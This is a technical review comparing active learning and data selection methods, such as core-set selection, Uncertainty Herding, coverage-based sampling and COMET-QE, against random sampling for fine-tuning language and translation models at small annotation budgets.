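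In the five-point core-set example, suppose that A is labelled, $\sigma=1$ and the model is equally uncertain about every point, so that $U=1$. Ignoring the division by $N$, labelling the isolated point E adds 1 to the score. Labelling either of the neighbours C and D adds 1 for that point and $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$ for the other, so the method picks C or D, whereas core-set selection picks E. If the model were twice as uncertain about E as about the others, labelling E would add 2, and the method would pick E too.

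Two adjustments move the method from favouring dense regions to uncertainty sampling as labels accumulate. The first rescales the model's confidence to match its accuracy on some of the labelled examples. A model trained on few labels is usually inaccurate, so rescaling makes its uncertainty nearly the same everywhere, and the method selects examples from dense regions. The second sets $\sigma$ to the smallest distance between two labelled examples. As the labelled examples become more crowded, $\sigma$ shrinks until each example counts only for itself, and the method becomes uncertainty sampling.

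The next table gives the average difference from random sampling in percentage points. The CIFAR-10 network was trained from scratch. For DomainNet, another image dataset, Bae and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model. MaxHerding is the same method without the uncertainty term.

| Method | CIFAR-10, low budgets | CIFAR-10, high budgets | DomainNet, low budgets | DomainNet, high budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
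| Entropy | −1.8 | +2.2 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Core-set | −2.7 | −10 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| TypiClust | +3.7 | −0.8 | +3.1 | −3.2 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 | +0.1 | +6.2 | +1.0 |
| Uncertainty Herding | +5.5 | +3.0 | +7.4 | +2.3 |

The DomainNet results are more relevant to language models because they come from fine-tuning. They show that pre-training doesn't always remove the benefit of choosing typical examples. But Bae and colleagues sorted the budgets into low and high by hand, and describe the low ones as those where methods that pick representative examples win. The table is therefore good evidence of how large the differences can be, but not independent evidence of the budget at which the switch happens.

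### What limits learning at each stage

Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, argue that no fixed number of labels separates small budgets from large ones. They define the stages by what currently limits the model, and find three:

- At first, the labelled set doesn't resemble the pool well enough, and typical examples help most.
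- Next, the labelled examples are not spread widely enough, and methods such as core-set selection do better.
- Finally, the remaining errors lie near the boundaries between classes, and uncertainty sampling works best.

To find the stages, they tracked measures of each limit as the number of labels grew and looked for points where the trends changed.

| Dataset and model | First switch | Second switch |
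|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 5,000 labels | 8,300 labels |
| CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | 6,700 labels | 37,900 labels |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained features | 700 labels | 11,000 labels |

CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. With features from a network already trained on the unlabelled images, the first switch came after about a tenth as many labels. This agrees with the idea that pre-training moves a model along the curve before any labelling. Even so, 500 labels would fall within the first stage in all three cases.

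The number of stages is less certain. Machnio and colleagues prove that what limits learning must eventually change, but their proof doesn't establish that there are three stages or what order they come in. They compared models with one to five segments, and their statistical criterion kept improving up to five on every dataset. They chose three as a compromise between fit and simplicity.

They also tested a strategy that switches methods at the detected points, and it did better than using a single method throughout. But the program needs results from the whole labelling process to detect those points, and someone choosing which 300 examples to label couldn't have those results in advance.

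Machnio and colleagues found that Uncertainty Herding was the worst method they tested on CIFAR-10 with ten new labels per round, which conflicts with the claim that it works at every budget. In their plots, it selected ambiguous images from the start, when it should have selected images from dense regions. Perhaps ten labels are too few to rescale the model's confidence properly, although Machnio and colleagues don't test this.

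TypiClust's results also depend heavily on which pre-trained network supplies its internal vectors. On a dataset with 100 image classes, it barely beat random sampling when it used one network's vectors, but reached more than 50 percent accuracy when it used another's with the same number of labels.

### Has anyone shown this for text generation?

TypiClust's results, the tests of Uncertainty Herding and the three-stage account all come from image classification. There doesn't seem to be a published test of either method on text generation with a few hundred labels, and the closest evidence is mixed. IDDS, which also favours dense regions of the pool, had no consistent advantage in the nine-dataset study. Flores and colleagues' finding about easier sentences gives some support to choosing typical examples first, but a sentence that a model translates well isn't necessarily typical.

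*CRAFT* (2026) uses a similar approach in translation. It groups English sentences into clusters and draws from each in proportion to its share of a validation set, then chooses pairs whose Hindi side also fits that set. Fine-tuning on the selected pairs gave a BLEU score of 43.34, compared with 41.21 for a rival selection method. But all 33 million sentences it chose from already had translations. The full method can't be used to choose which sentences to translate, because only its first step works without existing translations.

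Typicality may also be less useful in text than in images. The densest part of a pool collected from the web may be near-copies of the same standard notice, and labelling one of them would teach a model little about translation. The test sentences may also come from a different source, as they did in Flores and colleagues' experiments, so a sentence typical of the pool may be unusual in the test set.

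A fairly simple test of the idea would be to divide a pool into 100 clusters, choose the most typical sentence from each, and compare this selection with a random sentence from each cluster and with an ordinary random sample. Flan-T5 on Afrikaans would be a good first test, because it was clearly still at an early stage after 100 sentences. If typical sentences don't help there, they are unlikely to help Llama 3.1, which had much less left to gain.

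## Hard examples against broad coverage in fine-tuning language models

A random sample may work well because it resembles the pool, whereas a set of hard examples usually comes from only part of it. To test this explanation, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (7 billion), on subsets of labelled data. Random subsets often gave the best results and were also the most representative of the pool, but the evidence that they did well because they were representative is weaker than it looks.

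### Five measures of difficulty

Pandia and colleagues ranked the examples by each of five scores and trained on the hardest. The table shows how much compute each score takes relative to perplexity.

| Score | An example counts as hard if | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | the model gives its text a low probability | 1 |
| Confidence | the correct answer has a low probability on average during training | 9 |
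| Variability | that probability changes a lot during training | 9 |
| Variance of gradients (VoG) | the effect of the input words on the output keeps changing during training | 9 |
| Pointwise V-usable information (PVI) | the question hardly helps to predict the answer | 18 |

Confidence and variability come from dataset maps. PVI compares two fine-tuned models, one trained on questions with their answers and the other on the answers alone:

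$$\text{PVI}(x,y)=\log_2 p(y\mid x)-\log_2 p(y\mid \varnothing)$$

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 with the question and 0.2 without it, the PVI is 2 bits. If the question raises the probability only from 0.2 to 0.25, the PVI is 0.32 bits, and the example counts as hard.

Every score except perplexity requires first training on the full labelled dataset, and PVI requires doing so twice, so nobody could use those four scores to decide what to annotate. The study examines discarding labelled data. Like the Oracle experiment, it tests whether hard examples are useful for training, not whether an active learning strategy can find them.

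### Subsets of 97 to 334 questions

Pandia and colleagues ran their main experiments on three multiple-choice datasets about everyday common sense, training on 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 75 percent of each. *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) contains questions about how people feel and what they will do next. *Cosmos QA* (Huang, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) contains questions about passages from personal blogs. CommonsenseQA has 9,741 training questions, according to *TSGP* (2022).

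| Dataset | Training questions | Questions in 1% | Updates at 1% | Llama 3 before fine-tuning | Llama 3 after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 9,741 | 97 | 3 | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| Cosmos QA | 25,588 | 256 | 6 | 60.6% | 85.3% |
| Social IQa | 33,410 | 334 | 9 | 63.3% | 75.5% |

The smallest subsets therefore match the annotation budgets in the translation experiments, and so does 5 percent of CommonsenseQA, or 487 questions. But Pandia and colleagues used batches of 128 and three passes through the data at every size, so a model trained on 97 questions received only three parameter updates, whereas Flores and colleagues made 13 updates in a single pass over 100 sentences. A subset that looks poor after three updates might have done better with more training.

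Random sampling was competitive at every subset size and often came first. The best difficulty score depended on the dataset but not on the model. Variability did well on Social IQa, and VoG did well on CommonsenseQA and Cosmos QA, so someone with a new dataset wouldn't know which to use. D² Pruning, which balances difficulty and diversity, did even worse on CommonsenseQA and Cosmos QA when the subsets were small, and sometimes left the model less accurate than before fine-tuning.

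Strong pre-training can't fully explain these results. Pandia and colleagues kept only datasets on which full fine-tuning raised accuracy by at least 10 points, so there was room for a good selection method to help.

### Measuring coverage

To find out how well each subset represented its pool, Pandia and colleagues compared the two in four steps:

1. Run each question and its answer through the model before fine-tuning, and keep the internal vector at the last token.
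2. Sort the vectors into $k$ clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres and keeps moving the centres to the middle of their groups.
3. Calculate each cluster's share of the pool, $P(j)$, and its share of the subset, $Q(j)$.
4. Measure the difference between the two sets of shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

With $M(j)$ for the average of $P(j)$ and $Q(j)$, the divergence is

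$$\text{JSD}=\frac12\sum_j P(j)\ln\frac{P(j)}{M(j)}+\frac12\sum_j Q(j)\ln\frac{Q(j)}{M(j)}$$

It is 0 when the shares are identical and $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) when the two sets have no cluster in common. Because the result depends on the clustering, they averaged it over ten random seeds and many values of $k$, from 2 up to the size of the subset.

For example, suppose a pool has three clusters, and we compare three subsets of 100 examples with it.

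| Set | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Divergence from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| Random subset | 64% | 24% | 12% | 0.002 |
| Evenly spread subset | 33% | 33% | 34% | 0.077 |
| Hard subset | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.173 |

For the hard subset, the averages $M(j)$ are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.35. The second cluster adds nothing, because its share is the same in both sets, and the rest comes to

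$$\frac12\Big(0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.45}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.35}\Big)+\frac12\Big(0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.45}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.35}\Big)\approx 0.173$$

The evenly spread subset includes plenty of every kind of example, but it represents the pool much less accurately than the random subset does. The smallest cluster's share of the evenly spread subset is more than three times its share of the pool.

### Does coverage explain the scores?

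Random subsets had the lowest average divergence on every dataset, with both models and at every size, as expected because a random sample tends to have the same shares as its pool. Pandia and colleagues' main evidence that coverage matters is the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy, which they calculated for each model and dataset. The correlations range from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets closer to the pool generally produced more accurate models.

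However, each correlation combines subsets of all six sizes. Larger subsets usually score higher because they contain more training data, and they also resemble the pool more. Matching the pool's cluster shares could require moving 99 percent of a subset's examples to other clusters if the subset holds 1 percent of the pool, but never more than 25 percent if it holds three quarters.

Size alone could produce correlations this strong. There were six ways of choosing examples, counting random sampling, and six sizes, which makes 36 subsets for each model and dataset. Suppose that every larger subset has a lower divergence and a higher accuracy than every smaller one, but that among subsets of the same size the two are unrelated. The expected rank correlation is then

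$$-\Big(1-\frac{6^2-1}{36^2-1}\Big)\approx -0.97$$

This correlation is stronger than any of the published values, even though coverage here does not predict which of two equally large subsets is better. Real learning curves level off and overlap, so the effect of size would be weaker in practice, but the published correlations do not rule out size as their main cause.

One could check this by calculating the correlation separately at each size. If, among the subsets of 256 Cosmos QA questions, those with the lowest divergence still gave the best models, size couldn't be the reason. With only six such subsets, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so one would need to combine the results from both models and all three datasets.

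Even that would not separate the effect of coverage from that of difficulty, because five of the six subsets consist of hard examples by design, while the random one is both easier and more representative. A better test would hold one of the two constant. Pandia and colleagues ran a similar test. They divided the pool into clusters and compared taking the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster with taking a random one. Both methods drew the same share of examples from each cluster. Choosing the harder examples brought no gain, and with small subsets it sometimes lowered accuracy, as it did for Llama 3 on CommonsenseQA.

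They take this as a sign that their method succeeded because of its coverage. The result also suggests that hard examples can be worse to train on even when they come from all over the pool, which agrees with the translation results on difficulty. If so, poor coverage explains at most part of why the hard subsets failed.

In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 on 53 sets of equal size, each containing 10,000 instructions with responses, and correlated several measures of each set with the quality of the resulting model. They repeated part of the experiment with Qwen 2.5.

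| Measure | What a high value means | Correlation, Llama 3 | Correlation, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | Every pool example has a chosen example nearby | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Partition entropy | The set is spread evenly over the pool's clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Sum of cosine distances | The chosen examples are far from one another | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Facility location had almost no relationship with quality for Qwen, though it should have done best if coverage were what mattered. The high correlations for Llama 3 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because any sensible measure would rank some of the 53 sets low. Some of these sets contained few distinct examples copied many times (only 100 in one case), and others came from weaker sources.

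The differences were small among sets chosen from the same main pool without deliberate copying. On AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 judges the responses, random sampling scored 75.47, choosing evenly from k-means clusters scored 75.46, and greedy core-set selection scored 75.30. Yang and colleagues' own method, which scored 78.07, selects examples that differ from those already chosen. It gives more weight to differences where the pool is dense, which reduces the advantage of isolated examples. This is some evidence that combining spread with density can beat random sampling, although the comparison used 10,000 examples, at least 20 times the budget in the translation experiments.

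### Five hundred examples from a mixed pool

Pandia and colleagues also built a selection method from their coverage measure. It divides the pool into one cluster for each example to be selected, then picks an example at random from each cluster. TypiClust is similar but picks the most typical example from each cluster. On the three multiple-choice datasets, the new method did about as well as random sampling and only occasionally better.

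They expected it to help more with a varied pool, so they tested it on the data that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) assembled in *Tülu 3* to train a general assistant. They drew a pool of 50,000 examples from this mixture of mathematics, code, conversation and other tasks, so 1 percent of the pool is 500 examples. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 on each subset and tested the resulting models on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBH (difficult reasoning problems) and HumanEval (writing short Python programs).

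| 500 examples chosen by | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High perplexity | 61.6 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| High variability | 61.6 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| Low confidence | 61.7 | 45.2 | 15.7 |
| VoG | 61.0 | 45.7 | 30.5 |
| Random sampling | 60.9 | 47.4 | 30.8 |
| Coverage | 61.6 | 48.6 | 30.5 |
| All 50,000 examples | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

Fine-tuning on the perplexity and variability subsets greatly lowered scores on BBH. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 scored 49.6 on BBH before any fine-tuning. The test conditions may have differed, but a fall from around 50 to 11.5 means that the model could no longer use an ability it already had. With 2,500 high-perplexity examples, it scored 47.2. Such a quick recovery would make sense if the smaller subset had taught the model to write its answers in a format the automatic scoring couldn't read, though Pandia and colleagues don't report whether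 this happened.

Some ways of choosing 500 hard examples were disastrous in these results, but VoG, which also selects hard examples, came close to random sampling on all three tests. On MMLU, random sampling had the lowest of the six scores, but they were all within a point of one another.

With 500 examples, the coverage method beat random sampling by 0.7 points on MMLU and 1.2 on BBH but lost by 0.3 on HumanEval. The published scores have no margins of error, and random sampling's HumanEval score rose from 30.8 to 36.5 and then fell to 31.1 as the subset grew from 500 to 5,000 examples, so a one-point lead could easily be noise. Across all five subset sizes, up to 25 percent of the pool, the coverage method won 11 of 15 comparisons and tied one. That is better evidence of an advantage, but most of it comes from subsets far larger than 500 examples.

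### Why a mixed pool is harder to cover

Pandia and colleagues argue that a random sample represents a single-task pool well but may be unbalanced when the pool contains many tasks. For a random sample of $m$ examples and $k$ clusters, the expected divergence is roughly

$$E(\text{JSD})\approx\frac{k-1}{8m}$$

as long as most clusters have several examples in the sample. With 500 examples it is about 0.002 for 10 clusters and 0.025 for 100. The formula contains nothing about how different the clusters are, so a random sample from a mixed pool is just as close to its cluster shares as one from a uniform pool. What changes is the number of distinct groups that matter, and the cost of missing one. A model that sees too few questions about jealousy can still learn from questions about anger how to answer Social IQa. It is unlikely to learn how to read a table from examples of algebra.

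In the full Tülu 3 mixture, about 36 percent of the examples are mathematics, 15 percent are code and only 0.5 percent involve tables. A random 500 would include about 75 examples of code, and rarely fewer than 60. It would include only two or three examples with tables, and about one sample in twelve would have none:

$$(1-0.005)^{500}\approx 0.08$$

If the table examples form separate clusters, the coverage method always includes some. This would matter to someone who needs the model to read tables, but it explains little about the results on MMLU, BBH and HumanEval, because none of those tests is mainly about tables and a random sample already contains plenty of mathematics and code.

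Taking one example per cluster also doesn't preserve each group's share of the pool. With three clusters, it would give the evenly spread subset from the earlier example, which had a far higher divergence than the random subset. The mismatch is smaller with 500 clusters, because k-means puts more centres where examples are dense, but the method still over-represents small, isolated groups. Its gains on Tülu 3 may therefore come partly from selecting examples that are more evenly spread than the pool.

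Pandia and colleagues took each vector from the end of the question and answer together. Before annotation only the question exists, so using this method to choose what to annotate would require taking the vector from the question alone. The clusters might then be different, particularly if the original ones partly reflected which answer was correct.

### A spread-out set can still be unrepresentative

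The random subsets that Flores and colleagues compared were too similar to test the value of coverage, so the weak correlations between diversity and translation scores don't contradict the idea that coverage matters. Their distance measure also measures only spread, so a hundred unusual sentences scattered around the edges of the pool would count as very diverse but represent the pool badly.

The theory behind core-set selection has the same ambiguity. Sener and Savarese's bound depends on the largest distance from any pool example to its nearest labeled example. Chilamkur and Hochbaum (2026), in *Diversity-Based Active Learning*, cite a newer proof that replaces the largest distance with the average, which is never larger. The five points from the first core-set example show how much this changes which examples are selected.

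| Labelled points | Largest distance to a label | Average distance to a label |
|---|---|---|
| A and E (the isolated point) | 4.12 | 1.82 |
| A and D (next to C) | 6 | 1.60 |

The old bound favours labelling E and the new one favours D, because one far-off example can determine the maximum distance but has little effect on an average over 10,000 sentences. Finding the set with the smallest average distance takes too much computation, and according to Chilamkur and Hochbaum the fast approximations work badly.

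### Diversity depends on where it is measured

Chilamkur and Hochbaum therefore kept the greedy core-set rule but changed how it measures distance. They trained random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees, on 20 datasets of ordinary numerical data. Each run began with 100 randomly chosen labeled examples and added 25 at a time until it reached 400. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

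One version of the rule measured distances between the raw features. Another used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions that best separate the classes among the examples labeled so far. A third compared the class probabilities that the current model predicted, so two examples were far apart only if the model gave them different predictions. The table gives accuracy after 400 labels on four of the datasets.

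| Dataset | Random | Core-set, raw features | Core-set, LDA | Core-set, class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringnorm | 93.1% | 73.5% | 86.2% | 95.5% |
| Spambase | 92.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% | 95.5% |
| Texture | 91.7% | 93.0% | 93.1% | 96.9% |
| Madelon | 58.9% | 58.8% | 59.0% | 56.8% |

With raw features, core-set selection beat random sampling on nine datasets, lost on nine and tied on two. With class probabilities, it won on 19 of the 20. The difference was largest on Ringnorm, an artificial dataset with one widely scattered class and one compact class. When core-set selection used raw distances, it probably picked nearly all its examples from the scattered class. Those examples were diverse, but they left the model with few labels from the compact class.

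The exception is Madelon, a noisy artificial dataset on which the model was barely better than guessing after 400 labels, so the distances between its predictions were mostly noise.

The gains from class probabilities may be smaller than they look. On Spambase, this version scored 95.5 percent with 400 labels but 94.7 percent in a separate experiment with about 1,840 labels, half of the training data. Its scores with 400 labels had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If each run used a fresh test set of 920 emails, as described, the random split alone should produce a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Testing on all of the roughly 4,200 unlabeled emails would produce about 0.3. If the scores came from that larger set, a method could raise its score just by selecting the hardest emails for labeling, which would remove them from the test. This is only an inference from the published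 numbers, and it wouldn't explain why raw distances did so badly on Ringnorm.

For text generation, core-set selection has mostly used distances between averaged internal vectors. Those vectors may separate sentences by topic or length when the important difference is a grammatical construction that the model can't translate. *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) instead uses gradients, which describe how training on an example would change a model. Among five random sets of 10,000 mathematics examples, those with more varied gradients gave better results on unfamiliar problems. But calculating a sentence's gradient requires its translation, so anyone choosing sentences to annotate would have to use the model's own translation instead.

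## Machine translation studies in which selection beat random sampling

Selection has beaten random sampling in several machine translation studies, sometimes by two BLEU points or more. But most of them selected thousands of sentences, and some selected hundreds of thousands. None shows a clear gain at 500 sentences or fewer. The studies also used small models, many trained from scratch, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

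### Translating there and back

In *Empirical Evaluation of Active Learning Techniques for Neural MT* (2019), Zeng, Garg and colleagues compared nine selection strategies with random sampling. They first trained a model on 200,000 English–Spanish sentence pairs. In each round, they then selected 100,000 more from a pool of about a million and trained a new model from scratch. Eight of the nine strategies beat random sampling. The best averaged 30.29 BLEU over all rounds, compared with 29.54 for random sampling. It also beat random sampling on biomedical text and on two other metrics. They used a single split of the data and reported no repeat runs.

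The lead in the middle rounds was probably larger than the average, because the simulation ran until the pool was empty, and by then every strategy had selected the same sentences.

The winning score, round-trip translation likelihood (RTTL), uses a second model that translates in the opposite direction. The first model translates a sentence $x$ into $\hat y$, and the reverse model then estimates how likely it would be to recover $x$ from $\hat y$:

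$$f_{\text{RTTL}}(x)=-\frac{1}{|x|}\log p_{\text{rev}}(x\mid\hat y)$$

A high score suggests that the translation has lost some of the meaning. Suppose the first model translates "She left." as "Sie ging.", and the reverse model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 1 to the three tokens of "She left." The score is about 0.27. If the first model outputs only "Sie.", the reverse model might give "left" a probability of 0.05, which raises the score to about 1.03. In principle, some of the harmless uncertainty that affects entropy should not affect RTTL, because "Sie ging." and "Sie ist gegangen." both lead back to "She left."

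The advantage disappeared with less training data. In *COMET-QE and Active Learning for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Chimoto and Bassett (2022) trained a model with about 12 million parameters from scratch on 30,000 sentence pairs, then added 20,000 selected ones. They translated Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Spanish into English and ran each experiment five times. The table gives the average BLEU gain over the model trained on the first 30,000 pairs.

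| Strategy | Swahili | Kinyarwanda | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| RTTL | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| RTTL, matched for sentence length | 4.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| COMET-QE | 7.7 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

RTTL did worse than random sampling in all three languages. Chimoto and Bassett think that both translation models were too weak, so that errors in one direction added to errors in the other. RTTL also tended to pick text full of symbols or other noise.

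The winning strategy used COMET-QE, a neural network that predicts the quality of a model's translation from the source sentence and the translation, without a reference translation. Chimoto and Bassett selected the sentences with the lowest predicted quality. This is similar to the Oracle strategy in the nine-dataset study, except that COMET-QE can run before any human has translated the pool.

The lead over random sampling was 2.0 points for Swahili and 1.7 for Kinyarwanda. For Spanish it was only 0.3, less than the standard deviation between runs.

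### Longer sentences cost more

Chimoto and Bassett counted their budget in sentences, but translators usually charge by the word. The first 5,000 Swahili sentences that COMET-QE selected averaged 24.7 words, compared with 11 for a random sample, so translating them would have cost more than twice as much.

The difference shrank in later rounds because COMET-QE selected shorter sentences. Multiplying the published average lengths by the 5,000 sentences in each round gives the total number of words.

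| Strategy, Swahili | Words per sentence, first round | Words in all 20,000 sentences | Gain in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | 24.7 | 316,500 | 7.7 |
| Random | 11.0 | 216,000 | 5.7 |
| RTTL, matched for length | 10.2 | 206,500 | 4.1 |
| RTTL | 5.3 | 175,500 | 3.0 |

The methods rank in the same order by BLEU as by number of words. The price of translating COMET-QE's 20,000 sentences would cover about 29,300 random ones, and nobody has tested whether COMET-QE would still beat random sampling at equal cost. Per 10,000 words, random sampling gained 0.26 BLEU points and COMET-QE gained 0.24. This measure slightly understates COMET-QE's benefit, since extra words usually help less as the training set grows, but the results give no clear evidence that COMET-QE saves money on Swahili. The paper gives no sentence lengths for Kinyarwanda or Spanish.

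Length explains only part of RTTL's failure. The version that matched the lengths in the training data selected nearly as many words as random sampling and still scored 1.6 points lower.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning Approaches to Enhancing Neural Machine Translation*, avoided this problem by giving each strategy the same number of words. Choosing either the longest or the shortest sentences then did worse than random sampling.

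### Combining uncertainty with diversity

Zhao and colleagues introduced DelFy, the word-frequency score, and combined it with token entropy. They ranked the pool by each score and added the two ranks, so a sentence ranked first by DelFy and second by entropy had a sum of 3. They sent the sentences with the lowest sums to the translators.

Zhao and colleagues trained models between English and each of German, Russian and Lithuanian, with a final budget of 20 percent of each parallel corpus, or about 800,000 sentence pairs for German and Russian and 160,000 for Lithuanian. Flores and colleagues cite a price of up to $5 a sentence for specialized translation. At that price, even the Lithuanian set would cost up to $800,000. In the main experiments, the first round of sentences was random, and the strategies selected additional sentences in each of the next 11 rounds. Zhao and colleagues report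 no repeat runs.

Their largest leads over random sampling, between 2.5 and 5.6 BLEU points, come from a version in which the model also translated some sentences and trained on the results. The strategy chose which sentences people translated and which the model translated, while the baseline chose both sets at random. Some of the lead may therefore come from better machine-made data, especially as Zhao and colleagues argue that machine-made pairs need more careful selection than human ones.

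A separate experiment on Lithuanian and English, which seems to have used no machine-made pairs, gave smaller differences. Random sampling scored 18.5, token entropy 18.7, DelFy alone 19.1 and the combined method 19.8. Choosing the sentences with the lowest average token probability scored 17.5.

That experiment also tested the reverse of each strategy, selecting the sentences with the lowest scores. All the reversed strategies did worse than random sampling, by 1.6 to 2.6 points. This seems to conflict with the finding that easier sentences make better training data, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect. A model trained from scratch on 160,000 pairs has enough training to learn what easy sentences can teach it, while a pre-trained model fine-tuned on 500 pairs may not. Low entropy and a low DelFy score also don't necessarily mean a good translation.

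The strongest results at smaller budgets come from Azeemi, Qazi and Raza (2024), in *To Label or Not to Label*. Their method, hybrid uncertainty and diversity sampling (HUDS), works as follows:

1. Compute an uncertainty score $u(x)$ for each sentence from the average negative log-probability of its tokens.
2. Divide the range of scores into equal bands and group the sentences by band.
3. Turn each sentence into a vector with BERT, and average the vectors in each band to get its centre $c$.
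4. Measure the cosine distance $d(x,c)$ from each sentence to the centre of its band.
5. Select the sentences with the highest combined score:

$$H(x)=\lambda\,d(x,c)+(1-\lambda)\,u(x)$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, a sentence with an uncertainty of 0.8 and a distance of 0.1 scores 0.45. One with an uncertainty of 0.3 and a distance of 0.7 scores 0.50, so HUDS ranks it higher. The formula allows HUDS to select two near-copies of the same unusual sentence, since both would be far from the centre. Like core-set selection, HUDS also tends to select outliers.

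Azeemi and colleagues trained BART-base, a pre-trained model with 140 million parameters, on 4.5 million general English–German sentence pairs. They then adapted it to medicine, computing and law with 1,000 new sentences per round for ten rounds, and repeated each experiment with three seeds.

| Subject | Lead over random, about 2,000 sentences | Lead over random, about 10,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
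| Medicine | 1.40 BLEU | 1.88 BLEU |
| Computing | 1.51 BLEU | 1.16 BLEU |
| Law | 1.16 BLEU | 0.41 BLEU |

These leads could save a lot of translation. To beat random sampling with 10,000 sentences, HUDS needed only 6,000 in medicine and 4,000 in computing, but more than 8,000 in law.

However, the improvement almost vanished when Azeemi and colleagues scored the final translations on one of the subjects with COMET, which they describe as agreeing well with human judgement. HUDS scored 42.6 and random sampling 42.5. Perhaps HUDS mainly taught the model to use the same words as the references, without making the translations much better. Azeemi and colleagues also counted the budget in sentences and don't report how long the selected sentences were, so some of the BLEU gain may come from training on more words.

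At the smallest budget tested, 1,000 sentences, weighting the two scores equally gave a BLEU score only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than using uncertainty alone. IDDS, which favours sentences that resemble the pool, ended 4.1 points below random sampling on computing text, perhaps because the most typical sentences there were near-copies of one another.

### Choosing sentences to cover common words

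*SMOL* (Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for languages with little translated text. Part of it is a set of 863 English sentences that professionals translated into 81 languages. The researchers chose the sentences to cover about 5,500 common words, whereas DelFy mainly gives higher scores to sentences with rare ones.

They began with a greedy algorithm that repeatedly takes the sentence with the largest share of words still on the list. To test it, they trained a one-billion-parameter translation model on 294 language pairs, leaving out nine languages. They then fine-tuned it on existing translations in those nine languages, selecting the translations in four different ways.

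| Selection method | ChrF |
|---|---|
| Covering the word list | 31.7 |
| Random | 30.5 |
| Density-weighted diversity, from word sequences | 30.0 |
| Density-weighted diversity, from sentence vectors | 27.5 |

The word list beat random choice by 1.2 points. Caswell and colleagues don't report the number of sentences or runs, so it is hard to know how reliable the result is. Density-weighted diversity favours material that is common in the pool but new to the training set. In Zeng and colleagues' study, the version based on word sequences had beaten random sampling by 0.68 BLEU points, but it lost here.

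The final 863 sentences are a different set, and Caswell and colleagues did not compare them with 863 randomly chosen sentences. When they ran the greedy algorithm on text from the whole web, it picked nonsense such as "Sell hand mood situation connect proper decision today spread true." It also favoured short sentences. A researcher therefore looked through the 20 best candidates at each step, chose one and edited it if necessary. Such manual review is practical for a few hundred sentences and might improve other strategies, since none of the scores in the earlier experiments measured whether a sentence made sense.

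Fine-tuning Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 863 sentences in all the languages at once raised its average score from 35.6 to 38.3 ChrF. The sentences are therefore useful, but a random set might have produced much of the same gain.

Other recent work with large language models mostly selects from sentences that already have translations. In *Improving Translation Quality by Selecting Better Data for LLM Fine-Tuning*, de Mello and Takada (2025) fine-tuned four models on 10,000 Japanese–English pairs. Choosing the pairs with the highest predicted translation quality beat random choice by 0.6 to 5 BLEU points when translating into Japanese. But the method needs finished translations, and the experiment used one seed. When translating into English, two models have identical scores with random sampling, and identical scores with the winning method, which suggests a copying error.

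*Omnilingual MT* (2026) compares small professionally translated datasets after matching them for length. Adding a newer dataset to the existing ones helped somewhat, but scores stayed low with every dataset. The paper suggests that ordinary fine-tuning may not be enough to learn a language from so little data.

A small set of translations can also be used as examples in a prompt. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026), the average score over ten very low-resource languages rose from 37.5 with 50 random examples to 40.2 with 250 and 41.7 with 1,000. Since more examples helped, a better choice of sentences might help too. The study also compares random examples with ones retrieved for each test sentence, but retrieval requires an existing collection of translations, so this comparison doesn't show which sentences to translate first.

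### Was there any gain at 500 sentences?

Two more studies used budgets close to those in the translation experiments by Flores and colleagues. *Active Learning for Statistical Phrase-based Machine Translation* (Haffari, Roy and Sarkar, 2009) studied the statistical systems that preceded neural translation. One of the researchers translated the selected sentences himself, from Bangla into English, 100 at a time, up to 500. Two strategies looked useful, but all the BLEU scores lay between about 5 and 5.7, and extra translations sometimes lowered them. The researchers suspect the scores fell because the original training data came from a different translator.

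Zhou, Niehues and Waibel (2023), in *Train Global, Tailor Local*, chose about 1,000 lines of the Bible for translation into a new language, and a model then translated the rest. Every set of lines had the same number of words. Adding active learning to their training method raised the average ChrF score across ten languages by 1.9 points, and all ten improved. This gain is measured against the same method without active learning, so it may differ from the gain over random sampling.

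The next table puts the studies in order of budget. The row for *SMOL* comes last because its budget is unknown.

| Study | Starting point | Sentences selected | Gain over random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flores and colleagues | Pre-trained models | 100 and 500 | Significant in 7 of 54 comparisons at 100 |
| Haffari and colleagues, Bangla | 11,000 pairs and a dictionary | 100 to 500 | Less than about 0.7 BLEU |
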